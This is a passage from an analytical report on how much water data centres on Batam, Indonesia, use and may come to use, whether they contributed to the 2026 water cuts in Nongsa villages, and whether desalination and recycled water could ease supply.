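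Even the corrected figure is oddly high for a company that told Pratama it prefers air-based cooling to water-intensive systems. If that meant air-cooled chillers, the site would need only a small fraction of 881,000 litres. Either the forecast wasn't based on the site's cooling design, or the company meant "air-based" to describe only how heat leaves the servers.

BP Batam's projection for the nine centres also looks too high. It works out at nearly twice Singapore's median and well above even the 3.1 litres per kilowatt-hour calculated for a badly run tower. This assumes that the computers run at full power day and night, and at a more realistic 70 per cent, the figure would be 6.1.

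The most likely explanation is that 29 million litres a day is the supply BP Batam wants to have available, with a margin for peak days, rather than the average use it expects. Irfan Syakir of BP Batam told Pratama that the authority planned a treatment plant of similar capacity, 30 million litres a day, for the digital industry there. Alternatively, the megawatt figure may be wrong. At 2.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, 29 million litres a day would be enough for about 550 megawatts.

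### How much of the island's supply?

Pratama compares the combined 32 million litres a day with a total supply of 382 million, which gives a share of 8.4 per cent. The share would be 10.6 per cent using the 301 million on BP Batam's web page, which is probably out of date.

Most of that capacity is already in use. In early 2026 the treatment plants had only about 20 million litres a day to spare, less than the data centres' projected demand. BP Batam's planned expansion would raise that spare capacity to 44 million litres a day. The ten data centres would use nearly three quarters of it, leaving the rest for new houses and factories.

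Pratama also calculates that 32 million litres a day would meet the needs of 320,000 people at 100 litres each. Masanet objects to comparing the water that data centres evaporate with the water that homes take in, because much household water later goes down the drain. But Batam's residents are short of treated water, so it makes sense to compare how much data centres and homes each take from the pipes.

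The projection is probably too high for the ten data centres it covers. Together they have 341 megawatts of computing capacity. If all of them used cooling towers, they would need about 18 million litres of water a day at Singapore's median rate, or 24 million at Mytton's. But the projection leaves out the island's largest project, DayOne's 450-megawatt site at Kabil, which a forecast for all of Batam would need to include.

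### A range for 1,100 megawatts

The calculation below treats the official forecast of 1,100 megawatts as the power for whole sites, including cooling, and makes these assumptions:

- Sites with towers have a PUE of 1.3, about what AWS reports for both Jakarta and Singapore. Sites without evaporation have a PUE of 1.4, based on the difference in Nevada.
- Every site runs at full power all day, which makes each result a maximum for its type of cooling.
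- All the water comes from the public supply.
- Sites without evaporation use 0.05 litres per kilowatt-hour for everything else. This is the limit that Brazil sets for data centres that want its new tax advantages, as *Data Centers* reports.

| Cooling | Computers, megawatts | Litres per kilowatt-hour | Million litres a day | Share of March 2026 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaporation | 786 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.2% |
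| Half the computers on towers, half without evaporation | 815 | 1.13 | 22 | 6% |
| All towers, at AWS's rate in Singapore | 846 | 1.57 | 32 | 8% |
| All towers, at Singapore's median rate | 846 | 2.2 | 45 | 12% |
| All towers, at AWS's rate in Jakarta | 846 | 2.85 | 58 | 15% |

Batam's data centres would use a total of 85 million litres of water a day at the rate implied by BP Batam's projection, but that rate is probably higher than their average use.

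The real total could well be lower than the table's figures, because data centres often use less power than they request. In mid-2025, those in Johor were using about half of what they had requested. If the same happened in Batam, every figure would halve, and the highest would be 29 million litres a day.

Total water use depends heavily on the AI sites, which could make up around two thirds of the capacity. If they avoided evaporative cooling and the other sites used cooling towers at Singapore's median rate, the total at full power would be about 15 million litres a day. DayOne's Kabil site alone could use 18 million litres a day with cooling towers, or about 400,000 without them. The difference is more than twice what the Nongsa treatment plant normally produces.

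Company forecasts of water use can change quickly. Microsoft estimated in 2025 that it would use 1.9 billion litres a year near Jakarta by 2030, then cut the figure to 664 million. The Star's *Microsoft pledged to save water* (2026) reports that the company had updated its projections to include a new data-centre design and better information from sites it leases. Researchers disagree even more widely. Masanet used assumptions from published studies of the United States to produce two estimates for 2030 that differed by a factor of about 24, although that comparison includes water used to generate electricity.

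### Water at the power stations

Power stations can also use water, mostly for cooling. Masanet recommends reporting this water separately from water used at the data centre. That is especially useful in Batam because much of it may not come from the reservoirs, as coastal stations can use seawater for cooling.

At 1,100 megawatts, the data centres would use 26.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. Each litre of water that power stations consumed per kilowatt-hour would add about 26 million litres a day to the data centres' footprint. The published consumption rates that Masanet collects for different fuels and cooling systems range from zero to just under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. Rates for water withdrawn, which include water returned directly to a river or the sea, reach more than 200. Mistaking that figure for consumption would give Batam's data centres a footprint of over 5 billion litres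 a day, nearly 14 times the capacity of the island's treatment plants.

*Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) describes how saving water at a data centre can move some of the use to the power station. The effect in Batam is probably modest. Running the same 846 megawatts of computers without evaporation would take about 85 megawatts more electricity. Even if generating that electricity consumed 5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, it would use around 10 million litres a day, compared with the 44 million saved at the data centres. If the power stations used seawater, nearly all of the water saved would stay in the reservoirs.

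### The borrowed American figures

News reports about Batam often put a data centre's water use at 300,000 gallons (1.1 million litres) a day. TRT Haber gives this figure for a "typical" data centre, and iDNES.cz attributes it to American research. Global Voices takes it from DataCenterBoom!, a group that monitors the industry, and applies it to a "medium-sized" centre. The other common figure is 5 million gallons (18.9 million litres) a day, which The Jakarta Post's *Batam residents protest data center expansion as water shortages worsen* (2026) gives as the most a large site can use. Putterman (2026), in *Fact-checking Florida governor candidate James Fishback*, gives 300,000 to 500,000 gallons a day for a mid-sized centre and up to 5 million for a large AI one.

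These figures don't include the data centre's capacity in megawatts, climate or type of cooling, so they are of little use for predicting how much water a new one in Batam will need. For example, 300,000 gallons a day would cool about 21 megawatts of computers at Singapore's median rate of water use, but nearly 400 megawatts at AWS's worldwide average for 2025, which Techzine gives as 0.12 litres per kilowatt-hour.

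Multiplying the smaller figure by BP Batam's 16 projects gives 18 million litres a day. The larger figure gives 303 million, almost four fifths of the island's water capacity. The larger total is impossible for the projects now planned. For example, Golden Digital Gateway's first phase would have to use about 150 litres per kilowatt-hour.

Other sources give equally wide ranges. Eco-Business' *Southeast Asia’s data centres should be sited in more water-rich areas* cites research that puts a typical facility's use at between 25 million and 770 million litres a year, and a very large one's at over 2 billion. Hendra, the head of the Indonesian industry association, cited a global benchmark of 1 million to 5 million litres a day for very large centres. The upper figure is easy to confuse with the American figure of 5 million gallons, which is almost four times as much.

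The comparisons with households also understate how many people in Batam the water could supply. The Jakarta Post equates 5 million gallons with the daily needs of 10,000 to 50,000 people, or 380 to 1,900 litres each. At the 100 litres per person that Pratama uses for Batam, it would supply 189,000 people. Global Voices' 1,000 households would each be using over 1,100 litres a day, while a family of four in Batam would need 400 by Pratama's standard.

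AWS's fact sheet for Indonesia is a better guide because it gives both the total water withdrawn and the water used per unit of electricity. AWS withdrew 405.7 million litres in the country in 2025, or 1.1 million a day, which is almost exactly the American figure for one "typical" centre. But if the Jakarta WUE of 2.85 litres per kilowatt-hour covers the same sites, that water served computers drawing an average of only about 16 megawatts, less than a third of what NeutraDC-Nxera plans at Kabil.

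## Did the data centres cause the water cuts?

The data centres were probably not the main cause of the cuts in Nongsa. The villages' reservoir ran low, and the park seems to draw on a different one. But by late 2026 the park's data centres may have been using nearly as much water as the Nongsa treatment plant had lost, so it matters whether some of that water could have gone to the villages. Nobody has published the meter readings needed to settle this.

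### What each side says

Residents blame the data centres because of the timing of the cuts and the difference in water supply between the villages and the park. Dewi Susanti of Bakau Serip said her supply was regular until the data centres came, according to TRT Haber. Andi Lalang, who joined the blockade on 5 October, told The Jakarta Post that the trouble began with construction. In September The Jakarta Post had reported as fact that water was flowing smoothly to the data centres while nearby homes had none. The villages and the park get the same rain, so a lack of rain alone cannot explain that difference.

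BP Batam's head, Amsakar Achmad, told local media in October that the disruption "was not caused by data centres or AI or investors entering that sector", and blamed the weather and climate, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times. An industry source also told AFP that the park gets its water from the Duriangkang reservoir. If so, the park could have stayed supplied without anyone favouring it, because its reservoir still had water while the villages' reservoir was nearly empty. Berita Harian also says that a steady flow to the park does not prove the data centres were taking water meant for homes.

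On 21 September, BP Batam's deputy Denny Tondano said his office was still investigating why homes had lost their water. Two weeks later he ruled out the data centres. He blamed El Niño and said that homes and data centres in Nongsa rely on different supply systems, according to Tamil Murasu. In the published account, he does not cite any findings from the investigation.

ABH, which runs the pipes, blamed the cuts on drought and an electrical fault. TRT Haber notes that ABH did not say whether demand from data centres had contributed. An answer from ABH would have been more useful than BP Batam's denial, because ABH bills customers and so should have their meter readings.

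Gaw Capital, whose site is small, is the only data-centre owner AFP quotes. It mentioned its "closed-loop" cooling, advanced engineering, efficient building design and renewable energy. The quoted remarks do not include how much water the site uses or where the water comes from. AFP mentions DayOne, which runs most of the computers in the park, only in a list of companies.

The data centres could have contributed to the cuts in four ways. They could have taken water from the Nongsa reservoir, or used Duriangkang water that BP Batam could otherwise have sent to the villages. Construction could have damaged the supply or added to demand. BP Batam could also have put investors ahead of residents when it planned and repaired the network.

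### How much water do the data centres use now?

Without meter readings, this report can only estimate current water use, by multiplying the electricity the computers use by the litres of water they need per kilowatt-hour. The estimates below use two rates: 2.2 litres, the median in Singapore, and 4.2 litres, the rate implied by BP Batam's projection for 2032. The second is probably higher than the average rate, so it gives an upper estimate.

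In August 2025, JLL reported that about 6 megawatts of data centre capacity were in full use in Batam. Computers drawing 6 megawatts use 6,000 kilowatt-hours every hour. At 2.2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, that takes 3.7 litres per second, and at 4.2 litres it takes 7 litres per second. The higher figure is less than a fifth of the 40 litres per second that the Nongsa plant was producing in September 2026. It is 0.2 per cent of the island's production if that is 3,487 litres per second, as The Jakarta Post's *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies* (2026) gives it, though that number is probably an old figure for capacity.

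The load has grown a lot since then. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images and company statements to track large AI data centres. Its *Oracle Batam* (2026) covers DayOne's three buildings in Nongsa, which the American cloud company Oracle reportedly rents. TechNode Global also places Oracle's Batam cloud region, launched in July 2025, at DayOne's campus in the park. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings had 33 megawatts of computing power when they opened in about May 2025, and that the third raised the total to 72 megawatts in April 2026.

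That is far more than JLL's 6 megawatts for mid-2025, probably because JLL counted the capacity in use, which takes time to grow after a data centre opens, and Epoch AI counted what the finished buildings could support.

Epoch AI also estimates that the buildings contain Nvidia's B200 and B300 AI chips. If so, the park was already being used for AI computing when the protests took place, although the much larger AI campus at Kabil had not opened. Epoch AI lists the cooling system as evaporative towers, so a formula based on towers suits these buildings.

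It is less certain that the third building is open. Baxtel lists it as under construction, with 38 megawatts and a launch in the last quarter of 2026. Epoch AI cites a video DayOne posted in April that shows cooling fans spinning on all the buildings. The video is better evidence than Baxtel's directory entry, though fans also spin during testing. The table covers both possibilities and includes Golden Digital Gateway's 5.2 megawatts in every row for late 2026.

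| Load | Computers, megawatts | Litres per second at 2.2 litres per kWh | Litres per second at 4.2 litres per kWh | Million litres a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, capacity in full use | 6 | 3.7 | 7 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Late 2026, third building not open, half load | 19 | 12 | 22 | 1.0–1.9 |
| Late 2026, third building not open, full load | 38 | 23 | 45 | 2.0–3.9 |
| Late 2026, all buildings open, 70 per cent load | 54 | 33 | 63 | 2.9–5.4 |
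| Late 2026, all buildings open, full load | 77 | 47 | 90 | 4.1–7.8 |

The range for late 2026 is therefore 12 to 90 litres per second. The most likely figure is about 33, because the third building is probably open, data centres seldom run at full power, and 2.2 litres is a normal rate for towers in this climate. This figure may be a little high because Golden Digital Gateway says it mainly uses air cooling, but that site has only 7 per cent of the total capacity.

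Thirty-three litres per second is 0.8 per cent of Batam's water production, which the ombudsman reported as roughly 4,200 litres per second in January 2026. Even 90 litres per second would be only 2.1 per cent. The data centres therefore cannot explain why so many districts were short of water.

Growth in the number of customers explains more of the shortage. In July 2024 Denny, who then ran BP Batam's water business, said the city was about 300 litres per second short, so even minor faults affected customers' supply. *Air Tidak Mengalir Berhari-hari, SPAM Batam Gesa Pembenahan Pipa Rusak* (2024), a report on the Indonesian business site Bisnis.com, says he blamed a rise from 280,000 customers in 2021 to 317,000 in June 2024. DayOne's first buildings were still ten months from opening. Denny expected new plants to turn the deficit into a surplus of 230 litres per second, at least until the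 end of 2025.

By January 2026 there were about 25,000 more customers. If each were a family of four using 400 litres a day, they would need 117 litres per second, more than the highest estimate for the data centres.

In Nongsa, however, the same 33 litres per second is a lot of water. The local plant was producing 40 to 50 litres per second less than normal in late September, so the data centres' probable use was equal to at least two thirds of this shortfall. The estimate does not show which reservoir the data centres' water came from, or whether it could have reached homes.

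### Did the park draw on the Nongsa reservoir?

A 2017 notice offers some support for this idea. When the previous operator planned to shut the Nongsa plant for a night, its list of affected areas, published in Batam Pos, included "Tamarin" and "Citra Mas". Tamarin is the short name of the company that manages Nongsa Digital Park, according to Tempo's *Pembangunan PSN PDN Kominfo di Batam Ditunda* (2024), and Citramas is the park's developer. But work on the park began only in 2018, and either name could refer to another property nearby. The notice suggests that the area once relied on the Nongsa plant, but according to a park director, the data centres got a special pipe from Duriangkang.

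BP Batam, the park's management and an anonymous industry source say the park uses a different reservoir. All three have an interest in the matter, and none has published a map of the pipes or a meter reading. What happened to the reservoir in the autumn is better evidence.

If the data centres had been taking 33 litres per second from the Nongsa plant in late September, only 7 litres per second would have been left for all the homes and resorts it served. A hidden intake drawing straight from the reservoir would have emptied it faster than the operator expected. The water lasted about a month longer than forecast, but this is weak evidence against a hidden intake because the forecast may have been too cautious.

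The plant's closure is stronger evidence. The plant produced no water from 20 October to 25 November, and cooling towers need fresh water every day, yet none of the reports from those five weeks mentions a data centre shutting down. BP Batam could have switched the park to Duriangkang when it switched the homes, but the homes' replacement supply was weak, and large cooling towers could hardly have relied on it. The park most likely already had a better supply from elsewhere, so it is unlikely that water was diverted to it directly from the Nongsa reservoir.

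### Could the park's water have gone to the villages?

The two supplies had separate reservoirs, but by early September BP Batam was already sending Duriangkang water to some homes in Nongsa, and after 20 October it had no local plant to fall back on. Denny's statement in October that homes and data centres relied on different systems was therefore only partly true. It cannot explain why Teluk Mata Ikan lost its water in late November, when the village and the park were probably both drawing on Duriangkang.

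The police account of 19 September also raises doubts about how separate the systems are. In a Batam Pos report, police spokeswoman Nona Pricillia Ohei denied that water in the zone was fine, saying the damage to the pipes had affected everyone. The Jakarta Post, by contrast, reported that water was flowing smoothly to the data centres. If Ohei was right, the same damage affected both the zone and the villages, so they must share some of the network. Both accounts could be accurate if the park's offices and studios use the ordinary network and only the data centres use the special pipe.

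The data centres could have deprived the villages of Duriangkang water only if supply was short somewhere between the reservoir and the homes. Stored water was not short, since in November the reservoir was expected to last 250 days without rain. Its treatment plants have a combined capacity of about 2,925 litres per second. If they were running near capacity, removing the data centres' entire use, even at the full-load estimates of 47 to 90 litres per second, would have added only four to eight days.

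Treatment capacity is a more plausible bottleneck. The island had roughly 230 litres per second to spare in January, and DayOne's third building would take about 24 of that at full load. Denny said in February that production was already insufficient in some areas. Any added demand, whether from a data centre or a new housing estate, therefore made the problem slightly worse.

A small draw could have mattered most in the pipes to the north-east. Pressure loss from friction rises roughly with the square of the flow. If a main carrying 100 litres per second had to carry another 33, the pressure loss along it would increase by about three quarters, and houses on high ground would lose their supply first. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published the actual flows. A dedicated pipe would avoid the problem only if it ran all the way from the treatment plant instead of branching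 off a shared main.

A special pipe could also have supplied the villages if it was connected to their network. BP Batam could then have diverted some of the park's supply during the worst weeks, and 33 litres per second would have replaced most of what the Nongsa plant had lost by late September. The data centres would have had to reduce their computing or find other water. The published accounts don't cover whether such a connection exists or whether BP Batam considered using it. This is the strongest form of the residents' argument because it requires only that BP Batam could have shared the park's supply and did not, rather than that anyone secretly took the residents' water.

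### Did construction disrupt the supply?

Some accounts from the villages do not fit Andi's claim that the trouble began with construction. Epoch AI dates the clearing of DayOne's site to July 2022. Muhammad Iwan of Teluk Mata Ikan told Pratama around 2025 that the water had "run smoothly" since the shortage of late 2024 ended. In February 2026, a villager in Bakau Serip said shortages had not yet directly affected his community, which still used wells.

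The later part of the residents' timeline fits better. On 5 October Andi said homes had been without water for three to six months, which puts the start between April and July. Sulastri told AFP things had worsened in the previous six months. DayOne's third building probably opened in April, just before this period. But the reservoir's water level was also falling in those months, so the timing does not show which caused the cuts.

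The data centres' cooling is less likely to have caused the shortage of late 2024, because DayOne's buildings had not yet opened. Construction could still have contributed. Officials blamed faults in the pipes both then and in September 2026, but the published reports do not give the cause of the faults. Excavators and heavy trucks can break water mains, but old pipes also fail on their own. In January 2026 Ombudsman RI reported that BP Batam still had not fully dealt with problems it had identified when it took over the water system in 2020.

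There is little sign that data-centre construction damaged the reservoir's catchment. Mud from the national data centre site ran into the sea, according to Tempo, so at least part of that site drains away from the reservoir. The environmental group Akar Bhumi complains about damage near the dam, but its evidence is a sand-washing site.

Construction sites also use water, though not much. The economist Suyono Saputra expects a 50-megawatt centre to need a crew of at most 2,000. At 100 litres a day each, they would use 2.3 litres per second. Filling the closed cooling loop of a 38-megawatt building would take between 180,000 and 570,000 litres, at most about four hours of the Nongsa plant's output in late September. These amounts would matter only if a site took its water from the same weak pipe as its neighbours.

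### Did investors come first?

There is better evidence that BP Batam planned more carefully for the data centres than for the villages. The park got a special pipe from the largest reservoir, while the villages depended on one of the smallest. BP Batam also planned a treatment plant for the zone with around four times the normal output of the Nongsa plant. Irfan Syakir, the BP Batam director responsible for the zone, described this to Pratama as "the advantage of investing in the SEZ". But BP Batam could not find the money to repair the network in the 18 areas with chronic shortages. It described a new connection to Batu Besar as the permanent solution for Nongsa only after the Nongsa plant had closed.

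Suyono told The Jakarta Post in August 2026 that utilities should come before investment, because otherwise residents could face a supply crisis. BP Batam came closer to meeting that standard for the park than for nearby residents.

Unequal planning does not prove that the data centres caused the cuts. If the park had never been built, BP Batam might have left Nongsa dependent on the small reservoir anyway, as it left other neighbourhoods with poor pipes for more than a decade. The data centres' owners may also have paid for their own connections. Showing that investors' priority caused the shortage would require evidence that BP Batam delayed a repair or a pipe in the villages in order to serve the park. In the only known case of a repair linked to investors, in December 2024, Iwan thought that officials' worries about them had got the village's water back sooner.

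Officials have acknowledged a conflict between data centres and residents over water, at least in the future. Ariastuty Sirait, BP Batam's deputy for public services, told Pratama that the authority would eventually have to limit data centres because they "consume too much water, while residents are still struggling to get enough". In late September 2026 Amsakar said that heavy industrial use must no longer burden the reservoirs, according to The Jakarta Post's *BP Batam requires data centers to construct desalination plants after water crisis* (2026). Both remarks are consistent with the denial that data centres caused the 2026 cuts, because BP Batam expects the park's centres to need about ten times as much water by 2032 as they probably use now.

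### The records that would settle it

The confidentiality that Agus Hasan, the professor in Norway, complains about makes it hard for outsiders to assess the industry's effect on local water supplies. Experts cited by Reccessary describe the same problem across Indonesia, and want the government to require companies to report regularly on how efficiently they use water.

Sources disagree on how many data centres are operating. Lim gives seven for Nongsa Digital Park in late 2025 and mentions other reports of 15, while BP Batam counted two operating projects on the whole island in September 2026.

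Companies may have a commercial reason for secrecy, since competitors could work out from a site's water use how busy it is. But BP Batam could publish a monthly total for the whole zone, which would reveal less about any one company. Four kinds of records would answer most of the open questions:

- Monthly meter readings for each data centre, with the treatment plant that supplied it. If the park used 12 litres per second, sharing its water would have helped the villages only a little. At 47 it could have replaced nearly all the water missing in late September.
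- Flows between Duriangkang and Nongsa, with a map showing the special pipe and its connections. These would show whether more water could have reached the homes.
- Hourly pressure readings from the park and the villages. If the pressure in the villages fell whenever the cooling towers drew more water, the two probably share a main. Readings from 19 September would also show whether the park really lost its supply that day.
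- Construction permits and repair logs. These would show where building sites got their water, and whether anyone was digging near the pipes that broke.

Some of the pressure readings may not exist, since BP Batam was still only discussing remote sensors in March 2026.

Even without these records, the reservoir's recovery will provide a rough test, because the data centres will probably still be running when it is full again. If the Nongsa plant then returns to 80 or 90 litres per second and the taps in Bakau Serip and Teluk Mata Ikan run normally, drought was probably the main cause of the 2026 cuts. If the taps stay dry, the low reservoir cannot be the whole explanation.

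## Will desalination and other measures solve the problem?

Desalination, which makes fresh water from seawater, could supply all the water that Batam's data centres need, at a price their owners can probably afford. It would bring water to Nongsa's homes only if BP Batam also connected a plant to the villages' pipes. By early December 2026, work had started on one plant, at Kabil, which was about a year from opening.

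### What BP Batam ordered

BP Batam was interested in desalination before the 2026 protests. Around 2025 its deputy for public services, Ariastuty Sirait, encouraged data-centre companies to consider it, according to Pratama. Petromindo's *BP Batam studies seawater desalination project with $176 mln investment estimate* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the authority was studying a proposal for a very large plant of its own to supply homes and industry.

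The first firm condition applied only to DayOne. On 10 September BP Batam's head, Amsakar Achmad, said the authority had approved DayOne's expansion provided the company built a desalination plant, and that DayOne had agreed. Antara's *Pusat data di Batam bangun instalasi penyulingan air laut* puts the plant's cost at about 180 billion rupiah (10.6 million dollars).

Six days later Ariastuty confirmed that every data-centre company coming to Batam would have to build a plant, but she said the policy was still in process and she could not yet announce it officially (Widodo, 2026, *BP Batam Wajibkan Data Center Bangun SWRO, Ini Alasannya*). On 24 September another Batam Pos article, *Data Center Batam Bakal Wajib Punya SWRO, Ini Alasannya* (Putut ATP, 2026), reported in its headline that data centres "will be required" to have plants. Its summary reported only that BP Batam was encouraging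 data centres at Kabil and in the Nongsa zone to build them.

The Jakarta Post is just as ambiguous. It reports that BP Batam told all data-centre investors and developers to build desalination plants, but also that Ariastuty said the authority "only proposed" the technology. She spoke on 29 September, after several meetings with the companies.

The most likely explanation is that companies must find their own water, and BP Batam suggests desalination as the method. Amsakar had said a few days earlier that industries needing a lot of clean water should have their own sources. If this explanation is right, a company could also use recycled water, or cooling that needs hardly any water.

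None of these reports cites a regulation or mentions a penalty. The only date given is 2027, when Ariastuty hopes the work will be finished. It is also unclear whether the policy covers data centres already running. Widodo writes of companies "entering" Batam, and iDNES.cz, retelling a BBC report, refers to new data centres. The Jakarta Post's "all" could include the two operating sites, but the newspaper does not say they must stop using reservoir water. BP Batam can withhold approval from a new building, as it could have with DayOne's expansion, but it has less power over one already open.

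The Jakarta Post says the protests led to the policy. They may have hastened it, but Amsakar announced DayOne's condition nine days before the 19 September protest.

### How reverse osmosis works

The plants in Batam would use seawater reverse osmosis (SWRO). Water naturally flows through a thin membrane towards the saltier side, a process called osmosis, and reverse osmosis uses pressure to force it the other way. As Widodo describes it, pumps bring in seawater and filters remove sand, mud and other particles. High-pressure pumps then push the water against a membrane that lets water through but holds back the salt. Fresh water comes out, and very salty water, called brine, is left behind.

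The reports on Batam's plants give no energy figures, but the pressure that desalination requires allows a rough estimate. It takes about 27 bar to start pushing fresh water out of seawater through a membrane, and plants typically run at around 60 bar, some 25 times the pressure in a car tyre. Raising a cubic metre of water to 60 bar takes about 1.7 kilowatt-hours. If 40 per cent of the seawater comes through as fresh water, each cubic metre of fresh water requires 2.5 cubic metres of seawater, and so about 4.2 kilowatt-hours.

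The brine leaves at nearly full pressure, and modern plants use that pressure to help push in new seawater, which saves more than half the energy. Including pump losses, filtering and delivery, the total is usually 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre.

BP Batam projects that nine data centres in Nongsa Digital Park will use 29 million litres of water a day. Desalinating that much would take a steady 3.6 to 4.8 megawatts of electricity. The computers in those centres would draw 285 megawatts, so desalination would add less than 2 per cent to that.

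It would also leave about 44 million litres of brine a day, roughly 1.7 times as salty as the sea. Brine is heavier than seawater, so it sinks and can harm life on the seabed unless the plant dilutes it or spreads it widely. This matters at Teluk Mata Ikan, the fishing village where mud from a building site fouled the sea in 2024, because Equator Gate System has begun planning a desalination plant there for its AI data centre, according to Antara. Mud would also clog the plant's filters and membranes.

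A desalination plant can work through a drought, but a blackout like the one in October 2026 would stop it unless it had generators.

### What the water would cost

Industrial customers in Batam pay around 12,000 rupiah (72 US cents) for a cubic metre of water, while desalinated water costs 28,000 to 36,000 rupiah, according to Pratama. The range in Petromindo is narrower, 28,000 to 30,000. The extra cost for 29,000 cubic metres a day would be:

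29,000 × (28,000 − 12,000) = 464 million rupiah a day

29,000 × (36,000 − 12,000) = 696 million rupiah a day

That is 10 to 15 million dollars a year. If the 285 megawatts of computers ran at full power, this cost would add 0.4 to 0.6 US cents to each kilowatt-hour they used. Electricity in Johor costs at least 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, so the effect would be like a 4 to 6 per cent rise in the power price. BP Batam's projection probably overstates average water use, and at the median rate of water use in Singapore the rise would be 2 to 3 per cent.

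Indrama Purba of NeutraDC-Nxera told Pratama that desalinated water was "still expensive" and that using it would depend on what clients wanted. Cost could well matter to a company whose rivals pay a third as much for water. But if BP Batam applied the rule to every data centre, none would gain an advantage over others on the island by using reservoir water.

It is less clear who would pay to run DayOne's plant. Amsakar told Antara that DayOne would hand the plant over to BP Batam and wanted special treatment in return, which he considered fair. He also warned that upkeep was expensive and needed careful study. BP Batam, which already lacks the money to repair its pipes, would lose at least 16,000 rupiah on every cubic metre if it took on the running costs and charged DayOne the ordinary industrial price.

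### The Kabil plant

At the end of September Lianhe Zaobao reported that construction had begun on the first plant, at Kabil. It was to produce 700 litres per second, cost about 25 million dollars and take a year to build. Officials expected its capacity to reach 1,000 litres per second within two or three years.

The September report may have been referring to site preparation, because on 2 November *SWRO Data Center Segera Dibangun* (Sultan, 2026) still described the data centres' desalination project as about to start. Three days later Amsakar attended a groundbreaking ceremony at Kabil. Citramas, the group that developed Nongsa Digital Park, is building the plant for 32.8 million dollars, according to *BP Batam Perkuat Pasokan Air untuk Data Center* (Putut ATP, 2026).

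At 700 litres per second, the plant would make about 60 million litres of water a day. That is eight times what all of Kabil Industrial Park was using when Pratama reported, and slightly more than the highest estimate of water use for all of Batam's data centres at 1,100 megawatts.

It would be very cheap for a plant of that size. The table compares it with BP Batam's own estimates and two projects elsewhere. *Finished Water* (2008), in the American trade magazine Opflow, describes the first, a plant completed in October 2007. The second is a project in Gresik, East Java, that the Saudi company Acwa (2026) announced in August. All the costs are forecasts except the 2007 plant's.

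| Plant | Capacity, cubic metres a day | Cost, million dollars | Dollars per cubic metre of daily capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabil, September cost | 60,480 | 25 | 410 | Lianhe Zaobao |
| Kabil, November cost, same capacity | 60,480 | 32.8 | 540 | Putut ATP |
| BP Batam's own large plant | 224,640 | 176 | 780 | Petromindo |
| BP Batam's earlier estimate, read as 300 litres per second | 25,920 | 18.1 | 700 | Pratama |
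| Plant completed in 2007 | 10,000 | 14 | 1,400 | Opflow |
| Gresik, including a salt works | 62,500 | 400 | 6,400 | Acwa |

Gresik is almost the same size as Kabil but would cost at least twelve times as much. That price also covers a works that will turn the brine into 500,000 tonnes of industrial salt a year, so the 2007 plant is a better comparison. Larger plants usually cost less per unit, but Kabil's 410 to 540 dollars is still surprisingly low compared with the earlier plant's 1,400 dollars.

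The reported capacity may be wrong. One guess is that the 700 should be in cubic metres per hour, in which case the plant would make 16,800 cubic metres a day and cost 1,490 to 1,950 dollars per cubic metre of daily capacity, a much more typical price. Republika's *Fasilitas Sea Water Reverse Osmosis di Batam akan Dibangun dalam Dua Tahap* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that a desalination plant in Batam will be built in two stages, with supply rising to 10,000 cubic metres. If this means 10,000 a day at Kabil, the plant would be only a sixth of the size reported in September. That would fit DayOne's 180 billion rupiah better, at about 1,060 dollars per cubic metre of daily capacity.

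Pratama's article says BP Batam estimated that a plant with a capacity of "300 cubic meters" would cost 300 billion rupiah, but it gives no unit of time for the capacity. The intended figure was most likely 300 litres per second. The plant would then cost 1 billion rupiah for each litre per second, close to the 1.15 billion in BP Batam's 2026 study. At 300 cubic metres a day, it would supply 3,000 people and cost over 40 times as much per unit of capacity as the plant built in 2007. A capacity of 300 cubic metres per hour would also give a possible price, about 2,500 dollars per cubic metre a day, but that agrees less well with the 2026 study.

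Whether the Kabil plant has any water to spare will depend on its true capacity. With evaporative cooling towers, DayOne's site at Kabil could use 18 million litres a day, and NeutraDC-Nxera expects to need up to 3 million. A plant making 60 million litres a day could supply both and have 39 million left, but one making 10 million would meet less than half of their combined demand.

The AI campus at Kabil is due to start opening in the first quarter of 2027, but the desalination plant is not scheduled to be ready until the second half of the year. The published plans do not include a water source for the campus in the meantime. If the campus used reservoir water, the new policy would not protect the reservoirs during the dry months early in 2027.

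### Would any of it reach Nongsa's homes?

Amsakar told Antara that if a plant made more water than the data centres needed, local people could very possibly use the rest. This would require a connection to the public network, and pipes and pumps strong enough to reach the higher houses.

Equator Gate System's plant in Teluk Mata Ikan would be in the best place, because the village has repeatedly protested about dry taps. It would not have to be large to help. In Bali, a resort operator's desalination plant can make 1.31 million cubic metres a year, according to JPNN's *Canggih! ITDC Ubah Air Laut Jadi Air Bersih*. That is about 42 litres per second, roughly what the Nongsa treatment plant had lost by late September 2026. A plant of that size would cost about 48 billion rupiah at BP Batam's estimate of 1.15 billion for each litre per second, or about 85 billion at the 2007 plant's price.

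Residents would probably need a subsidy to use desalinated water. At full price, a family of four using 400 litres a day would pay 336,000 to 432,000 rupiah a month. That is still less than half of what Suwarni, the Tanjung Uncang resident, was spending on bought water in 2024.

BP Batam's own large plant could help the whole island. It would produce up to 2,600 litres per second, well over half of the island's present capacity, but Petromindo reported on 1 April that it was still at the study stage. At 28,000 rupiah per cubic metre, running it at full output for a year would cost about 2.3 trillion rupiah, more than BP Batam's entire annual budget. The authority was looking for private partners. In August, The Jakarta Post quoted the economist Suyono Saputra as calling desalination the long-term solution, but one that needs a lot of money and time.

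### Recycled water in Johor

Some data centres in Johor cool their computers with treated sewage. The Star's *Johor data centres turn to recycled water* describes a plant that Bridge Data Centres opened in Ulu Tiram in August 2025. A pipe brings waste water from a sewage works six kilometres away. One tank evens out the water's temperature and acidity, two more treat it with and without oxygen, and a membrane filters out solids before reverse osmosis. Waste water contains far less salt than seawater, so reverse osmosis needs less pressure and electricity than it does in desalination.

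The treated water is clean enough for washing hands but not for drinking. After it cools the computers, what remains goes into a river. The plant treats 5 million litres a day, and the company plans to expand it to 20 million. Another company, Computility Technology, opened a plant in Gelang Patah in March 2026 that treats 4 million. Ramli Paiman, who led the protest there in February, told reporters a few months later that he no longer worried about water because the company had told him it was using recycled water.

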